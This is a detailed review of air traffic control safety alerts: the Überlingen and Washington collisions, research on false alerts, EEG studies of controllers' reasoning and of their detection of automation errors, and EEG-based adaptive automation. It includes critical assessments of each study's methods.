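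As an invented example, suppose a conflict has a 1 in 100 chance of developing in a certain period, and the alert catches 95% of conflicts. Ignoring false alarms, the absence of an alert then reduces the chance that a conflict is present to about 1 in 2,000. If the alert is disconnected, the chance is still 1 in 100, but the screen looks the same. A controller who knew that the alert was off could have compensated by checking the traffic more often or keeping a colleague in the room. BFU similarly says that a controller should not handle traffic differently because an alert is available, but may plan more conservatively when it is not.

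The controller was alone at the time of the collision because his colleague had gone to rest at about 21:15, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The controller was moving between two workstations with different radio frequencies, and a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen took up much of his attention. He tried several times to telephone the airport about it, but the backup telephone system had a fault.

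| Time (UTC) | Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:32:59 | 153 | Zurich's visual alert would have appeared (calculated) |
| 21:33:24 | 128 | An alert appears at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre |
| 21:33:49 | 103 | Last moment for a normal descent to preserve separation |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The Zurich controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | Onboard systems command the 757 to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
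| 21:35:00 | 32 | Zurich's audible alert sounds once |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide |

The first time in the table follows from the alert's settings. The aircraft were approaching each other at about 710 knots, so they needed 33 seconds to cover the last 6.5 miles. Adding the 120 seconds of look-ahead gives

$$120 + \frac{6.5}{710}\times 3600 \approx 153 \text{ seconds}.$$

The controller would have had 50 seconds to notice the alert and give a routine instruction. BFU concluded that the alert would have drawn his attention and let him prevent the loss of separation. This cannot be proven, but it is plausible because the alert would have appeared on both of his screens, and he did order a descent once he noticed the conflict.

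An alert warned the Karlsruhe controllers of the conflict, but the Zurich controller, who had authority over the aircraft, saw no alert. The Karlsruhe controllers called Zurich eleven times without getting through, and their rules did not allow them to instruct another centre's aircraft without coordinating first.

Seven seconds after the Zurich controller finally ordered the Tupolev to descend, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued a command for it to climb. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend and continued, while the 757's crew followed their own TCAS command and also descended. BFU named both the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to go against TCAS as immediate causes, so the missing alert is only part of the explanation.

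The audible alert still worked, but it could no longer help much. Its threshold was 6.5 miles and the minimum separation that night was 7, so it would sound only after separation had been lost. It sounded only once and required no acknowledgement, and nobody in the control room heard it. Later checks found no technical malfunction. BFU concluded that even if the controller had heard the alert, it would only have stressed the urgency of the situation, because he had already told the Tupolev to descend. He repeated that instruction three seconds after the alert, and considered the problem solved once he saw the Tupolev descending. The radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, so the 757's descent could not have become apparent on his screen before 21:35:12.

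The BFU recommended that Zurich's workstations indicate when the conflict alert has failed or is unavailable. It also recommended that the audible alert be loud enough to notice and continue until the controller acknowledges it, although these changes would not make the alert sound any earlier.

### Do false alarms make controllers ignore true ones?

People may begin to ignore even loud and persistent alerts if most of them are unnecessary, a "cry wolf" effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, investigated whether this was happening in American control centres. Researchers had found such an effect in health care and in the monitoring of technical systems, and it had been part of some explanations of aircraft collisions.

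The same group's companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), gives figures for nearly the same data, covering 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. From the radar tracks, the researchers judged whether each alert was true or false, whether an aircraft changed its path in response, how long that took and whether separation was lost. They judged 47% of the alerts to be false. Wickens and colleagues found no relationship between a facility's rate of false alerts and missed or late responses to true ones, or losses of separation. The study therefore gave no evidence that false alerts had taught controllers to ignore warnings. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert went off.

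This is good evidence against a large effect in routine en-route work, because it comes from real traffic and controllers who were not taking part in an experiment. It is weaker evidence about rare failures. About 263 of the alerts were true, and even if controllers had responded to all of them, the data would still be compatible with controllers ignoring roughly 1 true alert in 90. The comparison also covers only five facilities, which may differ in traffic and working habits as well as in false alerts.

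Early action by controllers also makes the result harder to interpret. If a controller has already found the conflict, it makes little difference whether they still trust the alert. Trust matters most when the alert is the first sign of danger, as it would have been at Überlingen. Such cases may be only a small part of the sample.

After the Washington accident, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) drew on *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a study of how controllers respond to alerts. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the study analysed 607 conflict alerts from 5 en-route facilities and 17 terminal facilities, which handle traffic around airports. Controllers did not respond to 44% of the terminal alerts, and none of those unanswered alerts involved an operational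 error. When controllers did act, they did so before the alert in 67% of cases. A lack of response therefore often reflects a correct judgement that no further action is needed.

Estimates of how many alerts are unnecessary vary widely. The NTSB puts nuisance alerts at 81–87%. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated 62% for en-route facilities and 44% for terminal ones. Part of the difference from the 47% that Wickens and colleagues found may be due to what each group counted. An alert can be correct by the software's criteria and still be a nuisance because the controller has already dealt with the conflict.

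*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classified 313 of 315 alerts (99.4%) at one West African centre over 11 months as false. Controllers there received about one alert a day, but a true one only every five or six months. Many of the false alerts resulted from faulty input, caused by a misalignment in how the system combined position data from different sensors. The absence of a cry-wolf effect where about half the alerts are true does not show that controllers would respond well when almost all are false. The sample included too few true alerts to test this using response times.

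### Washington: an alert among many

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. One tower controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes. About two minutes before the collision, the helicopter's crew reported the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, which meant they would stay clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed.

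The NTSB reconstructed what followed from radar data and voice recordings. The conflict alert began at 20:47:33 local time, 26 seconds before the collision, while the controller was talking to another helicopter. Six seconds later he asked the Black Hawk's crew whether they had the jet in sight, and three seconds after that he told them to pass behind it. As he spoke, someone in the helicopter briefly pressed a transmit button, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor pilot replied that an aircraft was in sight and again requested visual separation. The controller approved this while the alert was still active. The alert stopped at 20:47:52 and started again at 20:47:59, the same second the aircraft collided.

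The controller did not issue the standard safety alert to either crew. This alert gives the other aircraft's position and, where possible, an immediate instruction to turn, climb or descend. The NTSB concluded that an alert could have enabled either crew to avoid the collision.

Staff in this tower told investigators that they heard conflict alerts "often". Alerts are audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the 30 minutes before the accident, although one alert could last through several transmissions. Radar replays for the final 18 minutes show five separate alerts. Controllers also reported alerts for aircraft on diverging paths, and alerts that continued after they had dealt with the problem. Visual separation probably added to the number of alerts, because the FAA sets no minimum distance for aircraft using it.

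The records do not establish that the controller had stopped taking the alerts seriously. He responded within six seconds, part of which he spent finishing another exchange. He later said he had noticed that the helicopter was "way closer" to the jet than it should have been. If he remembered correctly, he detected the danger but responded too weakly. The NTSB attributes the weak response to workload and time pressure, since asking a question takes less mental effort than composing a safety alert. Frequent unnecessary alerts might also have inclined him to check with the crew before ordering a manoeuvre, but the recordings cannot separate that influence from workload.

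Wilson's presentation to the Board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), called desensitisation to the alerts "a concern", which is weaker than a finding that it had occurred. Wilson, who chaired the investigation's group on air traffic control and human performance, also said that visual separation had worked many times before, so the controller expected the helicopter's crew to keep clear, and this made a slowly developing conflict harder to notice. That may help explain why the controller did not step in before the alert. This explanation is an inference from interviews and general knowledge of human performance, whereas the times of the alert and the controller's transmissions come from recordings.

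The Board also criticised the design of the alert. Three algorithms detect conflicts independently, some by predicting flight paths and others from the aircraft's current positions. All three produce the same sound and flashing "CA", so the controller has to work out how serious the conflict is. The Board recommended alerts that vary with severity, which it expects to reduce mental effort and probably speed up responses to the most critical conflicts. An FAA manager testified that available software improvements could give each algorithm its own colour or sound. Controllers would then know which calculation had raised the alert, but a prediction of an imminent collision may be more urgent than a warning about two aircraft that are already close and moving apart.

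## The Toulouse EEG study of routine, procedural and problem-solving work

The recordings from the Washington tower show what the controller said and when, but not whether he was following a routine or trying to work out what was wrong. Borghini, Aricò and colleagues (2017), in *EEG-Based Cognitive Control Behaviour Assessment*, tested whether brain activity can distinguish the two. They recorded EEG from controllers in a simulator in Toulouse during events designed to require each of Rasmussen's levels, which are practised skill, known rules and reasoning from knowledge. The EEG distinguished simple operations on the display from more demanding work fairly well. The evidence that it could identify problem-solving in particular is weaker, mainly because the events also differed in other ways.

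### A 45-minute session with six planted events

The participants were 15 experienced controllers with an average age of 40 and 22 final-year students with an average age of 23. The students came from the École Nationale de l'Aviation Civile (ENAC), the French civil aviation school that hosted the simulator. Borghini and colleagues describe all 37 as professional controllers in their abstract, although the 22 students were still in training.

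Each participant handled 45 minutes of traffic, with an average of 15 minutes each of easy, medium and hard traffic. Two people played all the pilots, and software changed their voices and added cockpit noise so that each aircraft sounded different. The participants rated the simulation as very realistic. An Italian air traffic specialist helped design six short events, two each for routine, procedural and problem-solving work. Three took place in easy traffic and three in medium traffic. The researchers added none to the hard period because extra events might have overwhelmed the controllers and made the scenario unrealistic.

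| Intended level | Event | What happened | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Distance | A specialist asked for the distance between two aircraft | Drag a measuring line from one to the other |
| Skill | Flight plans | A sheet of paper asked the controller to display the planned route of every aircraft under control | Open a menu and select the route for each aircraft |
| Rule | Climb request | A pilot asked to climb to 37,000 feet to avoid turbulence, which created a conflict | Approve the climb and move the other aircraft to 36,000 feet |
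| Rule | Descent request | A pilot asked to descend to 37,000 feet to avoid turbulence, with an expected conflict with an aircraft at 38,000 feet | Enter the new level and resolve the conflict |
| Knowledge | Route deviation | An aircraft turned away from its filed route | Call the pilot, check the flight plan and direct the aircraft back |
| Knowledge | Unseen traffic | A pilot reported avoiding an aircraft that the radar did not show | Look for the traffic, check the display filters and ask the pilot to confirm the level |

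Borghini and colleagues assigned a level to each event in advance, although an experienced controller may handle a route deviation with a familiar procedure. They partly allow for this, since they expected controllers in the knowledge events to analyse the situation and then return to the rule level after finding a suitable procedure.

### Is the pilot, the data or the system wrong?

The two knowledge events come closest to fault diagnosis, because in each the controller receives two contradictory accounts of the same flight.

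In the route deviation, an aircraft turned towards a point called HARRY instead of following its flight plan, and an alarm on the radar screen flagged the turn. When the controller called, the pilot claimed to be on the right route. The crew might have entered the wrong route in the aircraft's computer. Alternatively, the control centre might have had an old version of the flight plan, in which case the aircraft was where it was allowed to be and the alarm was comparing its position with the wrong route. The displayed position might also have been wrong. A controller could tell these apart by asking the pilot to read out the remaining waypoints, comparing them with the centre's flight plan, and checking whether successive radar positions matched either.

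The controller was expected to clarify the situation with the pilot, check the flight plan, and then instruct the aircraft to return to its original route. That instruction restores the expected traffic picture whether or not the controller has found out why the routes differed.

The unseen traffic was harder to explain. The pilot first reported a warning from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, and promised to call back. Ten seconds later the pilot urgently reported descending on a TCAS instruction. After another ten seconds the pilot reported being clear of the conflict at 38,000 feet. The controller's screen showed no other aircraft nearby, and the aircraft's label still read 39,000 feet.

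This left the controller with two discrepancies, a missing aircraft and a missing descent. The researchers expected controllers to check the display filters because a filter could hide the other aircraft, but it would not explain the unchanged altitude. A failure in the ground system's altitude data could explain the unchanged label but not the missing aircraft. A false TCAS warning could explain why there was no other aircraft, but the descent should still have appeared. The controller therefore had to consider either two separate causes or one broader failure, such as a display that had stopped updating. The controller could have tested for a frozen display by checking whether other aircraft on the screen were still moving and changing level.

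In the simulation, the person playing the pilot reported a descent without carrying it out. The label was right and the report was false, so there was no faulty sensor or calculation to find, and a controller had little reason to suspect a pilot of inventing a manoeuvre. Specialists sitting behind the controllers checked whether they carried out the events correctly, but Borghini and colleagues did not score what the controllers believed had gone wrong. The study can therefore show how controllers responded and what brain activity accompanied these events, but not whether anyone identified the cause.

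### Differences in theta and alpha power

Nine electrodes recorded the EEG, six over the front of the head and three over the parietal region. Borghini and colleagues filtered the signal, removed eye blinks, and then divided the signal into two-second windows, starting a new one every eighth of a second. They discarded the windows with other disturbances and calculated the power at each frequency in the rest.

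The theta and alpha bands differed slightly between participants. The researchers recorded each participant for a minute with eyes closed to find the frequency at which their alpha rhythm was strongest. They defined alpha as the frequencies within 2 Hz of that peak, and theta as the 4 Hz below the alpha band. A participant with a peak at 10 Hz had an alpha band of 8 to 12 Hz and a theta band of 4 to 8 Hz. The researchers also recorded a three-minute baseline in which participants watched two aircraft that were not in conflict and took no action. All the results are relative to this baseline.

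Borghini and colleagues expected frontal theta, which they took as a sign of working memory and decision-making, to be lowest in the skill events and highest in the knowledge events. They expected the same of parietal theta, which they linked to memory for procedures. They expected frontal alpha to fall below the quiet-watching level in the skill events and rise above it in the other events.

An analysis of variance tested whether each measure differed between the three kinds of event. Its statistic, $F$, compares the variation between kinds of event with the variation that remains unexplained, and is close to 1 if the kind of event makes no difference. The results also allow a rough estimate of the size of each effect. Leaving aside stable differences between people, the share of the variation that goes with the kind of event is

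$$\frac{2F}{2F+64},$$

where 2 and 64 are the degrees of freedom of the test.

| Measure | $F(2,64)$ | Share of variation | Skill and rule | Skill and knowledge | Rule and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal theta | 17.01 | 35% | Different | Different | No clear difference (p = 0.3) |
| Parietal theta | 4.11 | 11% | No clear difference | Different | No clear difference |
| Frontal alpha | 11.48 | 26% | Different | Different | No clear difference (p > 0.8) |

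Frontal theta rose substantially with the demands of the work, as predicted, but none of the three measures separated rule events from knowledge events. This distinction matters most for supervising software, because it separates a controller who accepts a familiar-looking turn by rule from one who has begun to question the data behind it. The two kinds of work may still produce different brain activity, since tests with only two events of each kind could easily miss a modest difference. Many participants may also have handled the "knowledge" events by rule after the first few seconds, which would make an average over the whole event look like rule-based work.

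The alpha result fits the prediction but not the explanation that Borghini and colleagues give for it. They write that frontal alpha falls further as people pay more attention, and they report that it fell most in the skill events. This implies that measuring a distance on the screen, which was supposed to be automatic, demanded more attention than working out why an aircraft had left its route. *Monitoring pilot trainees’ cognitive control under a simulator-based training process*, a later study of pilots, cites research in which alpha power fell as workload increased, including over fronto-central areas. On that evidence, the knowledge events should have produced the largest fall.

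The prediction came from a different theory, in which alpha rises while people search their stored knowledge and suppress irrelevant memories. That theory can explain why alpha was higher in the rule and knowledge events, but if it is right, a fall in alpha cannot also be a simple measure of attention. A simpler explanation is that the skill events made people look closely at small objects on a screen, whereas the other events involved more listening and talking. The difference in alpha may therefore reflect how much people used their eyes more than how automatic the work was.

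### A classifier trained on one set of events and tested on the other

Group averages can conceal individual patterns. For example, theta might rise during problem-solving at a left frontal electrode in one controller and at a right frontal electrode in another. The group average at either electrode may then barely change, even though each controller's recordings contain a consistent difference. Borghini and colleagues therefore also used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which measurements distinguish one category from another.

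Their classifier used stepwise linear discriminant analysis. It gives each two-second window a score,

$$\text{score}=w_0+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_mx_m,$$

where each $x$ is the power at one electrode and one frequency, and each weight $w$ reflects how much that measurement helps to separate the categories. The procedure adds useful measurements one at a time, drops those that no longer help, and stops when more of them would bring too little improvement. With nine electrodes and frequencies half a cycle apart, it had well over a hundred measurements to choose from. It kept about five per person on average.

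With that many candidates, some will separate two short recordings by chance, so a classifier must be tested on data it was not trained on. The researchers trained theirs on the first skill, rule and knowledge events and tested it on the second set, then did the reverse. Using windows from the same event for both training and testing would have made the test much too easy, because neighbouring windows shared almost all their data. A 30-second event yielded about 224 windows, but only 15 that did not overlap.

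They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC). For two categories, this is the chance that a randomly chosen window from one scores higher than a randomly chosen window from the other. For example, if two rule windows score 0.2 and 0.6, and two knowledge windows score 0.5 and 0.9, the knowledge window scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

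To measure chance performance, Borghini and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that a window from a rule event might be labelled "skill", and ran the analysis again. This kept the brain data intact but broke its connection with the events. If the classifier had done as well with shuffled labels, its success with the real ones would have come from fitting many measurements to little data. For the experts, the real labels gave significantly higher AUCs in all three comparisons (p < 0.002), including rule against knowledge. This shows that there was a real relationship between the brain data and the events, but a classifier can consistently beat chance and still make too many errors to be useful in a control room.

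Most of the students missed the route deviation, so Borghini and colleagues could not train and test a knowledge category for them and compared only skill with rule. The classifier again did better than with shuffled labels, but less well than for the experts. The researchers suggest that the students had not yet automated simple tasks, which would make their brain activity in the skill events resemble that in the rule events. This is plausible, and would be useful for training if it held up. But the experts were also 17 years older on average, and EEG rhythms change with age.

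### What else distinguished the events

The shuffled-label comparison rules out chance, but it does not show that the classifier detected Rasmussen's levels. The classifier could have used any other difference between the categories that was present in both sets of events.

The events differed, for example, in whether they involved talking with pilots. In both rule events a pilot called with a request, and in both knowledge events the controller had to sort out a discrepancy over the radio. The skill events required only work with a pointer or a menu. Speech moves the jaw, face and tongue, which produces voltages that can reach frontal electrodes, and those from the tongue are slow enough to overlap with theta. The researchers discarded windows with large or abrupt disturbances, but weaker ones could remain. They also left out electrodes over the brain areas that control movement, so that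 hand movements would not drive the result. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the skull blurs the signal.

The two rule events were also very similar. In both, a pilot asked to move to 37,000 feet because of heavy turbulence, and the controller had to enter a new level in the same menu. A classifier that recognised only this routine would have passed the test without recognising rule-based work in general. The knowledge events had less in common, which makes them the better test. However, Borghini and colleagues list the climb request immediately before the route deviation and the descent request immediately before the unseen traffic. If every participant met the events in that order, each rule event came just before a knowledge event. A gradual change in the signal, from tiredness or drying electrodes for example, could then have helped the classifier separate the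 two types.

The study's largest problem is that it does not separate the level of thinking from effort. Borghini and colleagues spread the events over easy and medium traffic to check that their measures did not simply follow workload, but this accounts for the difficulty of the surrounding traffic and not of the events themselves. Finding out why an aircraft has disappeared from the radar is harder than measuring a distance, and frontal theta tends to rise with effort. Separating the two would require a demanding skill task, such as measuring many distances against the clock, and an easy problem with no known procedure. Borghini and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic scenario could not contain "pure" examples of each level, and they propose more controlled tasks for later work.

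There are also inconsistencies in the numbers. In this kind of analysis, with three conditions and $n$ participants, the second degree of freedom is $2(n-1)$. A value of 64 means

$$2(n-1)=64,\qquad n=33.$$

An analysis of all 37 participants would have had 72 degrees of freedom. The comparison between experts and students has 32, which implies 34 people. Borghini and colleagues do not explain who was left out of either analysis.

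The missing participants cannot account for all the students who overlooked the deviation. There were 15 experts, so at least 18 of the 33 people in the main analysis were students. If "most" of the 22 students missed the event, at most 10 noticed it, so at least 8 students in the analysis had missed it. Their results for the knowledge level must either come from the unseen traffic alone or include brain activity from an event they had not noticed. Either could have hidden a difference between the rule and knowledge levels. Borghini and colleagues also write that the observers confirmed that all participants, including the students, carried out the events correctly, which is hard to reconcile with most students missing one.

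The comparison between students and experts raises a similar difficulty. Students had higher theta power than experts at both the frontal and parietal electrodes, and their alpha fell less. Borghini and colleagues conclude that the experts showed more memory consolidation and needed less attention. But they had treated higher parietal theta as the sign of memory consolidation and a larger fall in alpha as the sign of attention. By those measures, the students showed more memory consolidation and the experts used more attention. The students' higher frontal theta does fit the idea that beginners have to work harder at the same task.

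Finally, some of the researchers had a commercial interest in the field. The article lists BrainSigns, a company in Rome, among its authors' affiliations, and *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020) lists it for several of the same people. The article's reference for the classifier is a 2015 document by four of the researchers. Its title describes a method and device for estimating mental states, "in particular" workload. The commercial interest is a reason to want another group to replicate the results, though it doesn't make them wrong. The fact that the classifier's makers developed it to measure workload also strengthens the suspicion that it was responding to effort.

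### How people respond to a machine's errors

None of the six events in the Toulouse study involved an automated advisory. An alarm marked the deviating aircraft, but no software proposed a turn or a climb for the controller to judge. Researchers studying how people react to a machine's mistakes have mostly used simpler tasks and a different way of analysing EEG.

Researchers show people many correct and incorrect answers, line up the recordings at the moment each answer appears, and average them. Brain activity unrelated to the answer varies from trial to trial and largely cancels out. This leaves a series of small waves called the event-related potential. An early negative wave, called N2, typically appears over the front of the head about a fifth of a second after the answer appears. A later positive wave, called P3, tends to be larger when something is unexpected or relevant to the task.

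Bertille Somon and colleagues used this method in *Human or not human?* (2019) to compare how people supervise a human and a machine. Participants watched one or the other perform a version of the flanker task, in which the correct answer is the direction of a central arrowhead and the arrowheads around it may point the other way. Errors by both the human and the machine produced a large N2 followed by a P3, but the P3 was smaller for the machine's errors. The response to errors was also weaker when the task was more difficult.

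This result was useful because earlier work had mostly involved watching a body move. The review *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* notes that people who watch a human or an avatar may relate to its movements, and that the main theories of the brain's error response rely on signals from the observer's own motor system. Software that displays an answer makes no movement, but the experiment suggests that people can still register its errors through similar processes.

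It is less clear why the P3 was smaller for machines. People may find a machine's mistakes less relevant, or may watch a machine less closely because they expect it to be right. The observer's stake in the outcome could also matter. Musco, Sacheli and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow in the brain, while 24 people took turns playing notes with a partner. The partner, supposedly either a human or a computer, played the wrong note half the time. The researchers could tell the kind of partner from patterns of brain activity after these errors when the two had to produce a melody together, but not when each played for their own points. Because a controller works with an advisory tool toward a common goal, findings from people who merely watch a machine may not carry over.

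The arrowhead task differs greatly from air traffic control. The observer knows the right answer as soon as the arrowhead appears and can see at once whether the machine's answer matches it. A controller who reads wrong advice to "turn right ten degrees" has to project several flight paths to detect the error, and may notice it after one second, after thirty, or never. The EEG analysis needs to align recordings to the moment of detection, but in a control room nobody knows when that occurs. The arrowhead task also involves no other work, no consequences for anyone, and no need to find the cause of an error.

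A more recent experiment suggests that even the basic response depends on details of the task. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) asked 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States to watch what they believed were machine-learning models. A letter, S or H, appeared in white, followed by the model's answer in yellow. The models were right 60% or 90% of the time. The early negative wave was no different for errors than for correct answers, although it had differed in the similar experiment with arrows on which this one was based. Two later positive waves did differ between errors and correct answers. One of them, half a second or more after the answer, was larger for errors by the 90% model than for errors by the 60% model.

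Stites and colleagues interpret this late wave as a response to a rare and surprising event rather than to an error itself. If they are right, the wave would be ambiguous in a control room, because an unusual but sound advisory or a sudden radio call could also produce it. But errors in a working system are much rarer than one in ten, so a controller who noticed one might respond more strongly than these participants did. Telling participants beforehand which letter a model handled better did not change their brain responses or trust ratings, so they seem to have formed their expectations by watching the models.

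### Judging a wrong turn on a simplified radar screen

Of the later experiments, the one in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to an air traffic advisory. Participants supervised a single aircraft flying up a radar-like screen, with one obstacle directly ahead and five more off to the sides. The system announced whether it would turn left or right to avoid the obstacle ahead, and participants judged whether the turn was correct or would lead to another obstacle. A wrong turn corresponded to an unsafe solution in air traffic control.

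Somon and colleagues analysed data from 18 of the 20 participants, all of whom were new to the task. Each judged 300 turns over two days, of which 120 (40%) were wrong. The simulation froze when the system announced its turn. Participants had to wait a second before answering, so that the recording would not include brain activity from pressing the button, and then had unlimited time. Their answers had no effect on the aircraft, which always made the announced turn. Participants answered correctly 97.6% of the time.

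Theta power was higher after wrong turns than after correct ones, between about 0.16 and 0.45 seconds after the announcement. This agrees with earlier research on errors, but the increase was spread over much of the head and did not include the central electrodes where researchers usually find it. Somon and colleagues also found a smaller late positive wave for errors, although they had predicted a larger one. *Misleading Robot Signals in a Classification Task Induce Cognitive Load* describes midfrontal theta as an index of cognitive conflict, which can arise without an error when two pieces of correct information point to different answers.

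The early negative wave averaged −3.17 microvolts after wrong turns and −2.47 after correct ones, a difference of 0.7. This shows why the experiment needed so many errors. Suppose that unrelated brain activity varies by 10 microvolts from one trial to the next, an invented but plausible figure. For one participant, the uncertainty in the difference between an average of 120 wrong turns and an average of 180 correct ones is then

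$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{120}+\frac{10^2}{180}}\approx 1.2\text{ microvolts}.$$

That is larger than the difference, which becomes visible only after averaging over all 18 people. After a single wrong turn, the unrelated activity would be about 14 times as large as the difference. Classifiers that combine many electrodes and time points can do better than this calculation suggests, but they also need training examples, and a controller who meets one wrong advisory in a month cannot supply them. Somon and colleagues describe both the high error rate and the freezing of the simulation as unrealistic.

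The analysis also left out the turns that participants judged wrongly. That was sensible for studying error detection, and with so few mistakes there would have been little to analyse. The results therefore show only how brain activity differs between recognising a wrong turn and recognising a correct one. A control centre would want to distinguish a controller who has recognised a wrong turn from one who has accepted it, and the study did not compare these.

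By the end of the session, participants reported feeling sleepier and more bored, and their theta response to wrong turns had weakened. At the beginning, the response clearly differed between wrong and correct turns, but no difference was apparent at the end. Their accuracy stayed the same. Somon and colleagues suggest that the weaker response could become a marker of a supervisor who is slipping out of the loop. A less worrying explanation they offer is that participants had grown used to a system that was wrong 40% of the time and needed less effort to judge it. Because participants had unlimited time to answer and made almost no mistakes, the experiment could not show which explanation was right.

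## EEG measures of vigilance and workload used to adjust automation

Somon and colleagues suggested that a weakening brain response might reveal that a supervisor is slipping out of the loop. Other researchers have built systems that read a controller's EEG, estimate how alert or busy the controller is, and adjust how much of the work they automate. These systems run in real time in simulators, and one raised controllers' alertness by its own measure. Their designers have not shown that they help controllers catch faults.

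### The out-of-the-loop problem and adaptive automation

Sebastiani and colleagues write that a controller who is out of the loop may not notice a problem (a failure of detection), or may notice it but not understand it (a failure of diagnosis). They trace both failures to a decline in vigilance, the ability to stay attentive through a long and monotonous task, and to changes in the information that reaches the controller. Waking a drowsy controller addresses only the decline in vigilance, so an alert controller may still not know why the software turned an aircraft ten minutes ago.

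The proposed remedy is adaptive automation, in which the division of work between controller and software changes during the shift. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon*, list three possible triggers for the change: events in the traffic, the controller's performance, and signals from the body. Performance is a poor trigger for a supervisor, who does very little that anyone could score, and a missed conflict shows up too late for the change to prevent it. EEG is of interest because it provides data even when the controller is not acting.

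### MINIMA: an arrival sector that mostly runs itself

Di Flumeri and colleagues tested this idea in MINIMA, a European research project, with 14 professional controllers (average age 45) from ENAV, the Italian air navigation service provider. They supervised simulated traffic around Munich airport, with about 30 arrivals an hour on each of two runways and about 100 aircraft in 45 minutes. Software planned the arrivals and sent the aircraft their descent and speed commands. The controllers were to intervene only if two aircraft were in danger of losing separation.

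The simulator had two levels of automation, which the project numbered 2 and 0. These numbers have nothing to do with Sheridan's scale.

| Part of the work | High automation (level 2) | Low automation (level 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over an arriving aircraft | Software does it | Controller does it |
| Conflict predicted within 60 seconds | Software solves it | Software highlights the aircraft and the controller must act |
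| Aircraft off its path, or separation already lost | Software solves it | Software highlights the aircraft and the controller must act |
| Aircraft the controller has not looked at | No prompt | Software highlights it |
| Advisories and messages | Need no action | Need action |
| Size of the sector | Standard | Larger |
| Questions about the current traffic | None | Appear on the screen |

Low automation therefore gave controllers more help as well as more work. The prompt for neglected aircraft used an eye tracker and appeared once an aircraft had flown 1.5 nautical miles (30 seconds at 180 knots) without the controller looking at it. Because so many things changed at once, the experiment could not show which of them mattered.

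### How the system decided to switch

The system used EEG alone to decide when to switch levels. Fifteen electrodes recorded the signal, and software calculated the power of theta and beta rhythms over the front of the head and of alpha and theta rhythms further back. Beta is faster than alpha, at roughly 12 to 30 cycles per second. The classifier was the same kind as in the Toulouse study and was fitted separately to each person.

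To train the classifier, each controller first watched highly automated traffic for 15 minutes. The researchers asked one question about the traffic at minute 3, another at minute 5, and none after that. They labelled the first five minutes "high vigilance" and the last five "low vigilance", and the classifier learned weights that brought its score close to 1 in the early period and close to 0 in the late one. During the experiment, the software averaged the score over 30 seconds. Every five minutes, automation dropped to level 0 if the averaged score had been mostly low, or returned to level 2 if it had been mostly high.

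This rule suits a slow decline better than a sudden lapse. Suppose a controller's attention fails three minutes into a five-minute period. At the next check, attention has been low for only two of the five minutes, so the system does nothing. It reacts at the following check, seven minutes after the lapse began, which is several times the look-ahead time of a short-term conflict alert.

### Results with the system on and off

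Each controller worked one 45-minute scenario with automation fixed at the high level and one with the adaptive system, in random order.

| Measure | Fixed high automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Share of time classed as low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in score from the first to the last five minutes | 50% | 21% |

Di Flumeri and colleagues report a clear difference in the average score (p = 0.002). The project's own report, *Evaluation Results* (Berberian, Kraemer and colleagues, 2018), covers 13 controllers and shows a difference in the same direction, but a different statistical test gives weaker evidence for it (p = 0.042).

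The meaning of the score is less certain, because the same score triggered the switch and measured its success. The classifier's examples of "high vigilance" came from the first five minutes of calibration, when the controller had just started and was answering questions about the traffic. Low automation also put questions about the traffic on the screen, so the score could have risen because the situation resembled those five minutes, even if the controller would not have noticed a problem any sooner. Clicking, reading and giving instructions also change the EEG.

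The experiment also lacked a scenario in which automation switched at random times. Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that random switching would also slow the decline in vigilance, though less effectively. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot rule out that the benefit came simply from having something to do now and then, which a timer could provide without EEG.

The gaze results have a similar problem. Controllers looked at new aircraft sooner in the adaptive scenario (p = 0.045). The difference was largest in the periods that the EEG classed as high vigilance, when the average delay was about a third shorter than in the low-vigilance periods of the same scenario. According to Berberian and colleagues, the high-vigilance periods tended to coincide with low automation, when the software highlighted aircraft that the controller had neglected, so the highlights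 may have drawn the controllers' eyes.

Controllers also made slightly fewer fixations per second with the adaptive system, 4.3 against 4.6. Di Flumeri and colleagues first describe this measure as a sign of general activity "and therefore vigilance", which would mean that controllers were less vigilant with the adaptive system. They then interpret the lower rate as a sign of more careful looking. They may be right, but the measure is weak evidence for the adaptive system if either a higher or a lower rate can count in its favour.

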